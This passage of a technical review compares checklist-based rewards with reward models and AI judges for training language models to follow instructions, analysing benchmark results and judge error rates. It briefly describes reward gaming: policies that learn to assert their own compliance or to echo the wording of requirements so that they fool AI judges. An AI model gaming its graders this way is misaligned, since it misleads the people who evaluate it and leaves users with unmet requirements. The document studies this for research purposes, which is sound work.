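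By the same counts, RLCF's strict score improved by only one prompt, and the 1.3-point rise in its IFEval average comes almost entirely from the two loose measures. In practice, RLCF preserved strict compliance, while the other sources of feedback reduced it.

### More accurate scorers, weaker instruction followers

On RewardBench, the reward models picked the better response more often than checklist scores did in most categories. For reasoning, Skywork was right 98.1% of the time, ArmoRM 97.3% and checklist scores 88.5%. For ordinary chat, ArmoRM reached 96.9% and checklist scores 90.0%. For difficult chat questions, checklist scores came second at 80.7%, behind Skywork at 89.9% and ahead of ArmoRM at 76.8%. But the policies trained with either reward model did worse on IFEval and FollowBench than the policy trained with checklists, and worse than the policy before training.

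A more accurate scorer can train a policy that follows instructions less well, partly because accuracy doesn't show whether the errors have something in common. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 preference pairs, 1,000 differ mainly in whether the response kept to a word limit. Scorer A misranks 20% of all pairs at random. It still ranks the compliant response higher in about 800 of the word-limit pairs, so DPO pushes the policy toward compliance. Scorer B misranks only 10% of all pairs, but they are exactly the 1,000 word-limit pairs, because it scores longer answers higher. Training on its rankings teaches the policy to ignore word limits.

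Some evidence suggests that Skywork's errors do have such a pattern. RM-Bench tests whether scorers notice small errors when the responses also differ in style. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reprints results in which version 0.2 of the Skywork 27B model scored 88.9% on the easy cases and 42.1% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Guessing gives 50%, so style misled the model more often than not on the hard cases. ArmoRM scored 55.8% on the same cases. A scorer swayed by style could easily reward an unrequested introduction.

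RewardBench's pairs may also differ from the training pairs. Each RewardBench pair has one answer known to be better. Each DPO pair contained two responses by the same 7-billion-parameter policy to a WildChat request, and both could be acceptable. A scorer that is excellent at telling a correct proof from a wrong one may not be much use for deciding which of two similar emails follows the request more closely.

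Two details make the RewardBench gap less certain. For this test, the RLCF team wrote checklists without sample responses or reference answers, whereas the checklists used in training came from the stronger candidate-based method, so the scorer that did worse on RewardBench was not quite the one that trained the policy. Skywork's score may also be inflated. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, data for the first Skywork reward models overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, and the developers removed the overlapping samples for the next version. The RLCF preprint doesn't give the version of the Skywork model it tested, so it is unclear whether the overlap affected this comparison.

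Checklist-based scorers can show the same mismatch between accuracy and usefulness for training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, tested several reward models that write criteria and then compare two responses against them. GRPO training with the most accurate of these produced a policy whose responses asserted their own compliance and which scored below the untrained policy on IFEval. When they trained a checklist generator to predict human preferences better, its accuracy rose, but its checklists agreed less with expert-written ones. Viswanathan's team also cites earlier findings, including some from *RewardBench 2*, that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy.

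The mismatch between RewardBench accuracy and policy performance also depends on the skill measured. Training with Skywork, the more accurate of the two reward models on difficult chat, produced the best policy on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RewardBench accuracy did not predict constraint following, which is only one of the skills users want.

### The low score on safety

The largest gap on RewardBench is in safety, where checklist scores picked the better response in 71.4% of cases, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Much of this gap is probably because RLCF bases its checklists on the user's request. If a user asks for instructions to make a weapon, the checklist will contain items such as whether the response names the materials and gives the steps in order. A harmful answer can satisfy every item and outscore a refusal, which satisfies none. The universal requirement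 doesn't help much, since it rewards addressing the request directly.

Viswanathan and colleagues state that RLCF "is not designed as a substitute for safety alignment". Their experiments also don't show how it affects a policy's safety, because toxic conversations were filtered out of the training data and none of the five benchmarks measures refusals. A developer who used checklists alone would need to add items that require refusing harmful requests, or use another source of feedback for those requests.

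### How closely the tests resemble the training signal

RLCF gained the most on InFoBench (6.0 points) and FollowBench (3.9 points), the two benchmarks that grade responses in much the same way as its training signal. It gained 1.3 points on IFEval, which grades responses with programs, but the researchers warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise.

Some of this resemblance is harmless. A user who lists five requirements wants all five met, so a test that checks each one is useful and reasonable to train for. The risk is that the policy also learns to get high scores from AI judges without meeting the requirements. For example, a response might repeat the wording of a requirement without fulfilling it, which could mislead the judges in both training and the benchmark, but not a program that counts words.

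ArmoRM doesn't use checklists, so it is a useful control for the resemblance between RLCF's training and the InFoBench test. The policy trained with ArmoRM gained 5.4 points on InFoBench, about 90% of RLCF's gain, and the remaining difference is about 13 of the benchmark's 2,250 questions. The two policies tied at 84.2 on the easier instructions, and RLCF led by 0.9 on the harder ones. A good general reward model can therefore produce most of the InFoBench improvement, and the resemblance between training and test accounts for at most a small part of RLCF's lead over ArmoRM.

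On FollowBench, ArmoRM and Skywork both lowered the hard satisfaction rate, and RLCF finished 4.9 and 5.8 points above them, with its biggest improvement on constraints about content. This is the strongest result for checklists over reward models, but FollowBench uses the same method of grading as the checklists. Arena-Hard provides some independent support because its judge compares whole answers without a list of requirements. RLCF still gained 3.3 points over the untrained policy there, or 5.6 with style control, although Skywork gained more.

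### Independent checks and newer reward models

*OpenRubrics* (2025) re-evaluates the released RLCF policy on InFoBench and reports a score of 81.5, compared with 76.0 for the untrained policy. These scores are 2.6 and 2.1 points lower than in the original evaluation, but the gain of 5.5 points is close to the original 6.0. The 0.6-point difference between RLCF and ArmoRM is small compared with how much the same model's score on the same test varied between teams.

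Results on other benchmarks are weaker. On WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real users, *OpenRubrics* reports scores of 50.5 for RLCF and 48.7 for the untrained policy, though the second figure comes from another team's evaluation. On IFBench, a benchmark of complex instructions, it reports 28.2 for RLCF. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists the same score for the untrained policy. If both numbers are right, one round of RLCF didn't improve the IFBench score, but the match could also be a copying mistake. A second round of RLCF raised the score to 32.0.

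The reward models' results have been checked less. *OpenRubrics*, *Auto-Rubric* and the 2026 paper on alternating reinforcement learning all repeat the Skywork and ArmoRM results from the RLCF preprint, so their numbers come from the same experiment. Evidence from other policies doesn't provide a further check. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* keeps the headline gains but doesn't include a comparison with reward models for the Llama and OLMo policies.

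Both reward models date from 2024, and their successors are much better at ranking responses. *Open Rubric System* reports RM-Bench scores of 67.6% for version 0.2 of the Skywork 27B model and 69.2% for ArmoRM. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same developer, scores 92.8%. On the hard cases, where style favors the wrong answer, it scores 86.5%, compared with 42.1% for the older Skywork model. If the Skywork policy's compliance suffered because the reward model favored attractive formatting, the newer model should do less damage, but the RewardBench results are a reason not to assume this without training a policy.

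The closest experiment to a repeat of this comparison uses RM-R1, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two responses. In the paper on alternating reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against RM-R1. The resulting policy averaged 78.4 on IFEval, nearly the same as RLCF's 78.6, and scored 42.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with RLCF's 37.1. So a newer reward model improved chat without the loss on IFEval that Skywork and ArmoRM caused. But RLCF used DPO, so the change of algorithm may account for some of the improvement. The comparison also leaves out FollowBench, where RLCF had its clearest lead.

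*OpenRubrics* includes a small comparison with the same policy and DPO on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The untrained policy scored 21.6. Training with ArmoRM raised the score to 22.5, and training with the newer 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 raised it only slightly higher, to 22.7.

Newer checklist methods have removed most of RLCF's disadvantage in chat. The table below compares three of them with the original results for the same policy, all trained with one round of DPO. Rubric-RM is the scorer from *OpenRubrics*, and Rubric-ARM is the scorer from the paper on alternating reinforcement learning.

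| Scorer | IFEval | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 76.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | not given | 57.0 | 42.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 59.5 | 42.5 |

The AlpacaEval differences between Skywork and the three newer scorers are too small to rank them, especially across separate evaluations. The newer scorers lead Skywork by more on Arena-Hard, by 3 to 9 points. *Check Your Work* also reports that checklists beat reward models on AlpacaEval. It uses the newer Qwen3-8B and gives more weight to checklist items that separate good responses from bad ones.

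Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, however, are not pure alternatives to reward models. Like Skywork and ArmoRM, they were trained on comparisons of responses, but they write out criteria before choosing a winner. RLCF used no such comparisons, so its weakness on AlpacaEval may come less from the checklist format than from a lack of data on preferences people don't state.

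## Which failures improve: content, format, style and the number of constraints

RLCF's lead over the reward models was clearest on FollowBench, whose instructions can be grouped by type and number of constraints. The policy improved most on constraints about content and on instructions with five constraints. These results are based on small numbers, however, as the policy fully satisfied 21 more of 535 instructions after RLCF than before.

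### Four types of constraint

Jiang and colleagues built FollowBench by adding constraints to simple requests. A content constraint narrows what the answer may contain, as when a request for five films becomes one for five Chinese films released before 1990. A situation constraint adds background that should change the answer, such as a small child at home in a question about working remotely. A style constraint governs tone or manner, such as explaining US state names in the style of Shakespeare. A format constraint governs structure or length, such as putting facts about the moon in a two-column table.

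The table gives hard satisfaction rates by type for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the number of instructions in brackets. The two "only" rows are versions of RLCF that each used one kind of grading.

| Training | Content (125) | Format (150) | Style (150) | Situation (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 |
| Distillation | 57.6 | 61.3 | 85.3 | 80.0 |
| Skywork | 52.8 | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 |
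| ArmoRM | 58.4 | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 |
| RLCF | **66.4** | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 |
| RLCF, AI judge only | 55.2 | **68.7** | **91.3** | 80.0 |
| RLCF, programs only | 59.2 | 62.7 | 90.7 | **81.8** |
| GPT-4, for reference | 76.0 | 83.3 | 97.3 | 78.2 |

FollowBench has two more types, which test misleading examples and mixtures of constraints. Most models did especially poorly on these. RLCF's published averages equal the means of the four types in the table, so they exclude these two.

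RLCF reduced content failures from 50 to 42, format failures from 60 to 54, style failures from 19 to 14 and situation failures from 24 to 22. Content improved the most in percentage points, but style improved the most relative to where it started, with about a quarter of its failures removed compared with a sixth for content.

Skywork training instead raised content failures from 50 to 59. The form of the answers may be part of the reason. Three of the five content tasks, which make up 75 of the 125 instructions, require the model to extract information from a text, such as one named location in East Asia. These tasks have reference answers, and one task requires an exact match. A policy that adds introductions or formatting, as the Skywork policy seems to have done on IFEval, could fail even when it finds the right information.

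Viswanathan and colleagues describe content constraints as qualifiers on open-ended questions. Their example is a question about how economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision, followed by a request to consider inflation too. Only 25 of the 125 content instructions are open-ended questions. The researchers don't break the content result down by task, so the improvement could have come mostly from information extraction.

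The small gain on situation constraints is easier to explain, since half of those instructions are math problems, puzzles about time or space, or programming tasks. A checklist can help a judge reject a wrong solution, but it doesn't do much to help the policy find the right one. The policy also already matched GPT-4 on this type before the training, at 78%.

Chance could account for some of these differences. RLCF's gain on content is 6.4 points, and the standard error of that gain would be about 6 points if the two scores came from independent samples of 125 instructions. Testing both policies on the same instructions should reduce the error, but the 125 instructions are variations on only 25 original requests, which increases it. A second training run could also give a different result.

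### More constraints, larger gains

The next table gives hard satisfaction rates for the same policy by the number of constraints in the instruction. Each column covers 107 instructions.

| Training | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 80.6 | 72.3 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Skywork | 79.6 | 81.1 | 67.4 | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| ArmoRM | 86.4 | 82.9 | 69.0 | 63.9 | 49.7 |
| RLCF | **88.6** | **85.2** | **75.8** | **65.1** | **61.8** |

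RLCF's gain is smallest with one constraint (1.2 points) and largest with five (7.4), but it doesn't rise steadily. It is 4.6 points with two constraints, 3.5 with three and 2.9 with four.

With five constraints, RLCF raised the soft satisfaction rate, which counts individual constraints, only from 79.0 to 81.0. Per 100 responses, that is about 10 fewer missed constraints out of 500, while 7 more responses satisfied all five. RLCF therefore had to fix only one or two constraints in most of the newly complete responses.

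A small, uniform improvement would also produce larger gains on longer instructions. If a policy satisfies each constraint with probability $p$, and its misses are independent, its hard satisfaction rate with $n$ constraints is $p^n$. The one-constraint results give $p = 0.874$ before training and $p = 0.886$ after it. With five constraints, the expected change is

$$0.886^5 - 0.874^5 = 0.546 - 0.510 = 0.036$$

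or 3.6 points. So about half of the 7.4-point gain would be expected even if RLCF had taught the policy nothing special about long instructions. The other half amounts to about four of the 107 instructions.

### Training with only the judge or only the programs

Grading with both the AI judge and the programs gave the best average score. Removing the programs raised the format score from 64.0 to 68.7, the best of any trained version, even though programs in RLCF check syntax and format. It also lowered the content score from 66.4 to 55.2. Removing the judge instead lowered content to 59.2 but left style at 90.7, even though simple programs can't recognize styles such as Shakespearean prose. Neither kind of grading improved content on its own, but using both raised it by 6.4 points.

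The format result is especially surprising because RLCF's judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is weak at checking such constraints. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested it on pairs of responses in which one broke a constraint on length, format or keywords. The judge identified the better response in 19.7% of cases, compared with 60.6% for generated programs. Scores below 50% are possible if ties count as errors, which seems likely here. The judge probably does better in RLCF, which averages 25 of its scores from 0 to 100 and so seldom produces a tie. It would probably still misjudge more word counts than a program.

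One possible explanation is that FollowBench also uses an AI judge for the 120 open-ended questions among its 150 format instructions. A policy trained only on an AI judge's scores may learn to produce responses that such judges accept, including some that a program would reject. IFEval, which is graded by programs, could test this, but the RLCF team reports results for the judge-only and program-only versions of this policy only on FollowBench.

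The drop in content may have a different explanation. Programs can check whether a response contains a required word or name, and FollowBench treats required keywords as content constraints. Programs also affect which pairs the policy learns from. If two responses get the same score from the judge but only one passes the program, they differ by 50 points on that item, which could be enough to get the pair into the training set. Removing programs can therefore change the policy's performance even on constraints that no program checked.

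The differences may also be partly noise. Without the programs, there were 14 fewer successful content responses but 7 more successful format responses. Across all four types, full RLCF, which uses both the judge and the programs, did slightly better than either alone. It satisfied 403 instructions, compared with 397 for the judge-only version and 394 for the program-only version.

*VerIF* provides better evidence for combining programs with model grading. Peng and colleagues trained with GRPO, using programs to grade constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to grade everything else. They found that removing either kind of grading lowered performance notably. RLCF combines the two differently, averaging the program's score with the model's on items that have a program.

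### Starting from the base model

With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, RLCF did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on answers from WildChat. Removing the programs closed most of the gap. The breakdown by number of constraints shows where RLCF fell behind.

| Training of the base model | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 49.1 | 36.1 | 33.4 | 19.5 | 38.8 |
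| Fine-tuning on WildChat | 65.4 | 69.2 | **57.4** | **46.9** | **40.3** | **55.8** |
| RLCF | 70.6 | 67.7 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 28.3 | 51.7 |
| RLCF, AI judge only | **70.9** | **70.0** | 56.5 | 42.9 | 36.3 | 55.3 |

RLCF beats fine-tuning on WildChat by 5.2 points with one constraint but loses by 12.0 with five. A likely reason is that RLCF learns from the policy's own responses. The base model satisfied all five constraints only 19.5% of the time, so two attempts at a complex request would usually both be incomplete. The checklist could identify the better attempt but couldn't supply a complete answer to learn from. WildChat's answers, though imperfect, give the model examples of finished responses.

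Programs may also have been more harmful here because a base model produces more incoherent text, which can still pass a keyword check.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Judge-only RLCF satisfied more individual constraints than fine-tuning, with an average soft satisfaction rate of 70.2 compared with 68.4, but slightly fewer of its responses met every constraint.

### Do checklists make a model attend to the whole instruction?

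Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklist feedback encourages a policy to "attend to the full instruction", while other feedback may teach it to attend selectively. They present this as speculation, based on the improvement in content and on the scores that different graders gave to example responses. Their experiments don't test it directly.

In the example scores, the single-score judge failed to recognize gibberish when it gave full marks to both the correct Spanish translation and the garbled one. The request had no long list of requirements for the judge to overlook. On a question about how dyspraxia affects command at fire incidents, the same judge did separate a sensible answer from a garbled one, scoring them 100 and 0, while the checklist judge gave them 83.6 and 13.6.

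Skywork also ranked the good response first in both cases, so DPO would have learned the same preference from it as from the checklist. But Skywork scored the two good sentences containing "dense" almost as far apart as the correct and garbled translations, while the checklist judge gave the two sentences similar scores. Because the researchers kept the pairs with the largest gaps, training with Skywork could include many nearly arbitrary preferences that a checklist would filter out. Filtering them out could improve a policy without changing how much of the instruction it takes into account.

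Varying the number of judge samples gave results that provide some support for this explanation. When the researchers averaged fewer than 25 scores per checklist item, the policy did significantly worse on content and situation constraints. The checklists still covered the same requirements, so the drop must have come from noisier scores. Accurate grading therefore matters for content, whether or not covering the whole instruction also helps.

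The larger gain with five constraints fits the attention hypothesis, but several other results don't:

- Skywork's largest loss, 7.8 points, came on instructions with one constraint. If it had taught the policy to ignore parts of the instruction, longer instructions should have suffered more.
- For the base model, RLCF's advantage over fine-tuning disappeared as constraints were added.
- The judge-only version graded every checklist item but scored lower on content than the untrained policy.
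- Programs covered only a few items, yet training on them alone improved style and situation.

"Attend" can also refer to a language model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier word contributes to the next step of the computation. Increasing the weights on instruction words improves compliance, according to *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025). The paper's explanation is that other text in the prompt can otherwise outweigh the instruction. Checklist training could plausibly have a similar effect, but the RLCF team didn't measure these weights.

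The closest evidence is in *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), reuses responses that satisfy only some constraints. It deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction and rewards the response as a success under the shortened version, while still counting it as a failure under the original. This directly trains the policy to be sensitive to the instruction's wording. RLCF, by contrast, always compares two responses to the same instruction.

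In two example prompts, HiR increased attention to constraint words such as "capital letters" more than training with a partial-credit reward did. The partial-credit reward is closer to RLCF's, so this only weakly supports the idea that checklist scores alone redirect attention. HiR also made its largest changes to the attention layers' value parameters. These control what information a word passes on, while the query and key parameters set how much weight the word gets. Large changes to the values therefore don't show that the policy attends to different words.

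*MulDimIF* (2025) also found that GRPO training on constraints changed attention modules the most in six models. Neither study compared these changes with those from training on a reward model, so they may be a general effect of this kind of training.

FollowBench scores can also rise without item-level grading. When Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer GPT-5's responses over its own, its hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench rose from 61.5 to 66.7. Two item-based methods, reinforcement learning with a partial-credit reward and HiR, reached 63.4 and 65.1 respectively. But DPO lowered the model's IFEval score from 72.6 to 66.9, while both item-based methods raised it. So a FollowBench gain alone isn't evidence that a policy has learned to check every requirement.

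A more direct test would measure the trained policies' average attention weight on constraint words as they write their answers. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that this weight was generally lower when reasoning before answering made a model worse at following instructions. If the RLCF hypothesis is right in the technical sense, the weight should be higher after checklist training than after Skywork training, especially for constraints that the untrained policy missed.

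## Does the checklist help when the judge stays the same? Cohere's 2026 test

Checklists improved training when the judge was fairly weak, but with a stronger judge, a single overall verdict worked about as well. Saurabh Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere reported this in May 2026 in *Soft-SVeRL*. In each comparison, they kept the policy, instructions and judge the same and changed only whether the judge graded each checklist item or the whole response. This tests item-level grading more cleanly than RLCF's comparison with a single-score baseline.

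### One judge, two ways of grading

The researchers call their checklist method Soft-RLVR. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Soft-RLVR replaces the program with an AI judge and gives partial credit.

The policy was Command R7B, Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model, after some further training on math and code. Its 56,339 training instructions came from the dataset behind NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron models. Each instruction has at least one constraint of a type that IFEval uses, so programs can check every constraint exactly. The researchers kept these programs out of Soft-RLVR's rewards and used them to evaluate the policies and the judges. They also trained one reference run on the programs' results to show what an error-free grader could achieve.

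Before training, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each instruction from the instruction alone, as in RLCF's direct method. It was prompted to include every question essential to a completely correct response and to leave out questions about qualities that would merely improve one. During training, GRPO sampled groups of eight responses. For each checklist item, the judge read the instruction and the response and answered yes or no. The reward was the share of yes answers. Soft-RLVR's scoring is simpler than RLCF's because it weights items equally and uses one verdict per item instead of averaging 25 scores.

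In the comparison runs, the same judge read the whole instruction and response and gave a single yes or no, scored as 1 or 0. The judges were OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both could reason at length before each verdict.

### Less noise, but credit for incomplete answers

Averaging several verdicts reduces random error, but it also gives partial credit to responses that break a constraint. The Cohere team worked out when the benefit outweighs the drawback.

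Suppose a checklist has $K$ items, and let $Y_k$ be 1 if the response really satisfies item $k$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} Y_k, \qquad \bar{S} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k, \qquad \Delta = \bar{S} - S$$

$S$ is 1 only if a response satisfies every item, $\bar{S}$ is the share of items satisfied, and $\Delta$ is the credit an incomplete response gets for being partly right. For the moon table with its one overlong explanation, $S = 0$ and both $\bar{S}$ and $\Delta$ are two thirds.

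The analysis treats $S$ as the ideal reward. A training update makes a response more or less likely by an amount that depends on its reward. Changing the grader changes that amount but not the direction of the update, so the error in the update depends only on the error in the reward. The researchers measure the reward error as the average squared difference from $S$, which equals the variance (random error) plus the squared bias (error that remains on average).

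A yes/no verdict that comes out as yes with probability $\mu$ has a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is never more than 1/4. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the average of its verdicts, $\bar{J}$, has a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{J}) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k(1-\mu_k) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

With six items, the variance is at most 0.042, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict.

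The bias depends on how often the judge is right. To measure this, the researchers had both judges grade responses from the untrained policy and compared the verdicts with the programs' results. For the item-level rates, they used the true constraints as the checklist.

| Rate | Meaning | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Single verdict accepts a complete response | 0.477 | 0.552 |
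| $q$ | Single verdict rejects an incomplete response | 0.662 | 0.709 |
| $p'$ | Item verdict accepts a satisfied item | 0.873 | 0.860 |
| $q'$ | Item verdict rejects an unsatisfied item | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| $\alpha = p + q - 1$ | Overall value of the single verdict | 0.139 | 0.261 |
| $\alpha' = p' + q' - 1$ | Overall value of an item verdict | 0.590 | 0.572 |

An $\alpha$ of 1 means the judge makes no errors, and an $\alpha$ of 0 means its verdicts are no better than guesses. Both judges were much better at grading items than whole responses, mainly because they rejected fewer items that the programs accepted.

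The resulting theorem guarantees that the checklist reward is at least as close to the ideal as the single verdict, on average, in two situations:

$$S = 1 \ \text{ and } \ p' \ge p$$

$$S = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \left(1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

For a complete response, the judge only has to recognize satisfied items at least as reliably as it recognizes complete responses, and both judges easily meet that requirement.

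The ideal reward for an incomplete response is 0. The single verdict has a squared error of 1 when it is wrongly yes, which happens with probability $1-q$, the right-hand side of the condition. The expression $1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta$ on the left-hand side is the average checklist reward for the response. Its square is the bias term, and $1/(4K)$ is the upper bound on the variance.

With the 20B judge's rates and six items, the second condition becomes

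$$(0.283 + 0.590\,\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{24} \le 0.338$$

which holds only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.44. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage for the checklist only while an incomplete response satisfies less than about 44% of its items, or at most two of the six.

The next table uses the same rates to calculate the average squared error for each number of satisfied items, assuming independent errors.

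| Items satisfied, out of 6 | Ideal reward | Average checklist reward | Checklist error | Single-verdict error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The checklist is far more accurate for complete responses and for very bad ones, but less accurate for near misses. Adding items doesn't fix the lower accuracy on near misses, because it reduces only the variance. Even with unlimited items, the 44% limit would rise only to 51%. With the 120B judge, whose single verdicts are better, the limit for six items falls to 37%.

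### What the condition leaves out

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a checklist can still be more accurate when the condition fails. One reason is that the condition uses the largest possible variance, $1/(4K)$. Using the actual variance raises the limit in the example from 44% to about 47%, but this makes no difference with six items.

A more important reason is that the analysis compares each reward with a fixed ideal, while GRPO compares responses with each other. Suppose one response in a group of eight satisfies all six items and the other seven satisfy five. With perfect grading, partial credit gives rewards of 1 and 0.83, while an all-or-nothing reward gives 1 and 0. The GRPO advantages are 2.65 and −0.38 in both cases. The analysis counts the 0.83 as a large error, but in this example the error has no effect on training.

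Partial credit also lets the policy learn from groups with no complete response. If a policy completes an instruction 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight responses will contain no complete ones.

A checklist reduces noise less when the judge's errors on different items are correlated. A judge's overall impression of a response may inflate its verdicts on several items at once, and averaging doesn't remove an error that the items share. *Soft-SVeRL* acknowledges this but doesn't measure the correlation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay grading, found an average correlation of 0.26 between the unexplained parts of a judge's scores for different qualities of an essay. The figure ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges and depended heavily on the statistical method. If item errors had a correlation of 0.26, six verdicts would reduce noise only as much as 2.6 independent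 ones, and even an unlimited number of items would be equivalent to only 3.8 independent verdicts.

A good response tends to satisfy many checklist items, so agreement between verdicts doesn't necessarily mean they share an error. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a response's overall quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of item verdicts. Shared errors could account for some of the rest.

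The Cohere team also reports that 81.5% of the graded responses met a version of the condition that considers only bias. This is weaker support than it seems, because a response that satisfied only some of its constraints could meet that version only if it had at least 11 constraints with the 20B judge, and even more with the 120B judge. Nearly all the responses in the 81.5% must therefore have satisfied either all their constraints or none, and partial credit adds nothing in those cases. DeepSeek-R1's checklists mostly have five to eight items, so partly correct responses are probably more common in training.

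### The checklist wins with the smaller judge

Checklist training raised the policy's IFEval score from 73.9 to 84.2 with the 20B judge and to 85.0 with the 120B judge. Training on the exact programs raised it to 88.9, so training with the AI judges produced about 70% to 75% of that gain, even though the judges had no access to the programs or the true list of constraints.

| Judge | IFEval, single verdict | IFEval, checklist | Difference |
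|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8 | 84.2 | +3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6 | 85.0 | −0.6 |

The 3.4-point lead is about 18 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and the 0.6-point deficit is about three. If the two policies had answered separate sets of 541 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points. Using the same prompts reduces that error, but differences between training runs add to it. The researchers also report the best run from several learning rates for each setting, not an average of repeated runs. The result with the 120B judge is effectively a tie, and the lead with the 20B judge is probably real.

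The checklist policies did better on math, although the training data contained no math problems. With the 120B judge, checklist training raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 87.6 to 90.2. Training on the single verdict raised it to 88.0, and training on the programs raised it to 87.8. The researchers suggest that partial credit gives the policy more information. Another possibility is that DeepSeek-R1's checklists included questions about whether the content was correct, which the IFEval programs don't check.

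Checklist training, with only the 20B model as judge, also did better than imitating a stronger model on both IFEval and MATH500. Fine-tuning the policy on answers from GPT-OSS-120B brought it to 81.9 on IFEval but lowered its MATH500 score from 87.6 to 83.6. Imitation had also made the policy worse in the RLCF experiments, where even its IFEval score fell.

### Why a better judge needs the checklist less

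To be useful in GRPO, a judge has to score a complete response above a nearly complete one. The measured rates roughly indicate how well each kind of grading does this. Suppose one response satisfies all six items and another satisfies five.

With the 20B judge, the checklist reward is higher for the complete response by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 from random errors. The single verdict has a larger average difference, 0.14, but a standard deviation of 0.69. The average difference is therefore about half the standard deviation for the checklist and a fifth for the single verdict. With the 120B judge, these ratios are 0.46 and 0.39, so the checklist's advantage almost disappears.

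Correlated errors could put the single verdict ahead of the checklist. If errors correlate at 0.26, as in the essay audit, the checklist's ratio would be about 0.32 with the 20B judge and 0.30 with the 120B judge. The checklist would then still do better than the single verdict with the 20B judge but worse with the 120B judge, as in the IFEval scores. The calculation assumes that a single verdict catches a near miss as often as a worse failure. It probably doesn't, so these figures may overstate how well the single verdict does.

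In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why training on single verdicts worked at all, even though the 20B judge rejected more than half of the complete responses. They modeled GRPO with a yes/no grader that makes random errors and found that the policy improves if $\alpha$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative. When $\alpha$ is positive, errors mainly slow the improvement. Learning also changed direction at an $\alpha$ of about zero when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. Both Cohere judges have a positive $\alpha$ for single verdicts.

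Slower learning can still lead to a lower final score when training has a fixed length. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, found this pattern in several experiments. The result of the single-verdict runs is consistent with it, since the judge with the lower $\alpha$ produced the weaker policy after 500 steps.

The low acceptance rates also exaggerate how bad the single verdicts were. *Soft-SVeRL* gives the example of a request for two science fiction books, with the response to end in "Happy Reading!" A response naming *1984* and *Brave New World* can pass the programs, which check only the number of items and the closing phrase. The judge may reject it because critics often classify these books as political fiction. The measurement counts that rejection as an error, although it rests on a defensible reading of the request. If the judge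 rejects all eight responses to an instruction for such reasons, the policy learns nothing useful or harmful from that group.

As with reward models, accuracy is only a partial guide to a judge's value in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared yes/no verdicts on checklist items with scores from 0 to 10, using medical and scientific questions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the scores were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings, but training on them produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The scores also led to fewer ties between responses. Some of the checklist's advantage in the Cohere experiment may likewise have come from finer distinctions between responses.

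There is other evidence that weaker judges benefit most from checklists. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges of different sizes score pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other deliberately made worse. A checklist improved accuracy at every size, and the smaller judges gained the most. Each judge was given the whole checklist but returned only one score, so listing what to look for improved accuracy even without averaging separate verdicts.

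### A better checklist or a better judge?

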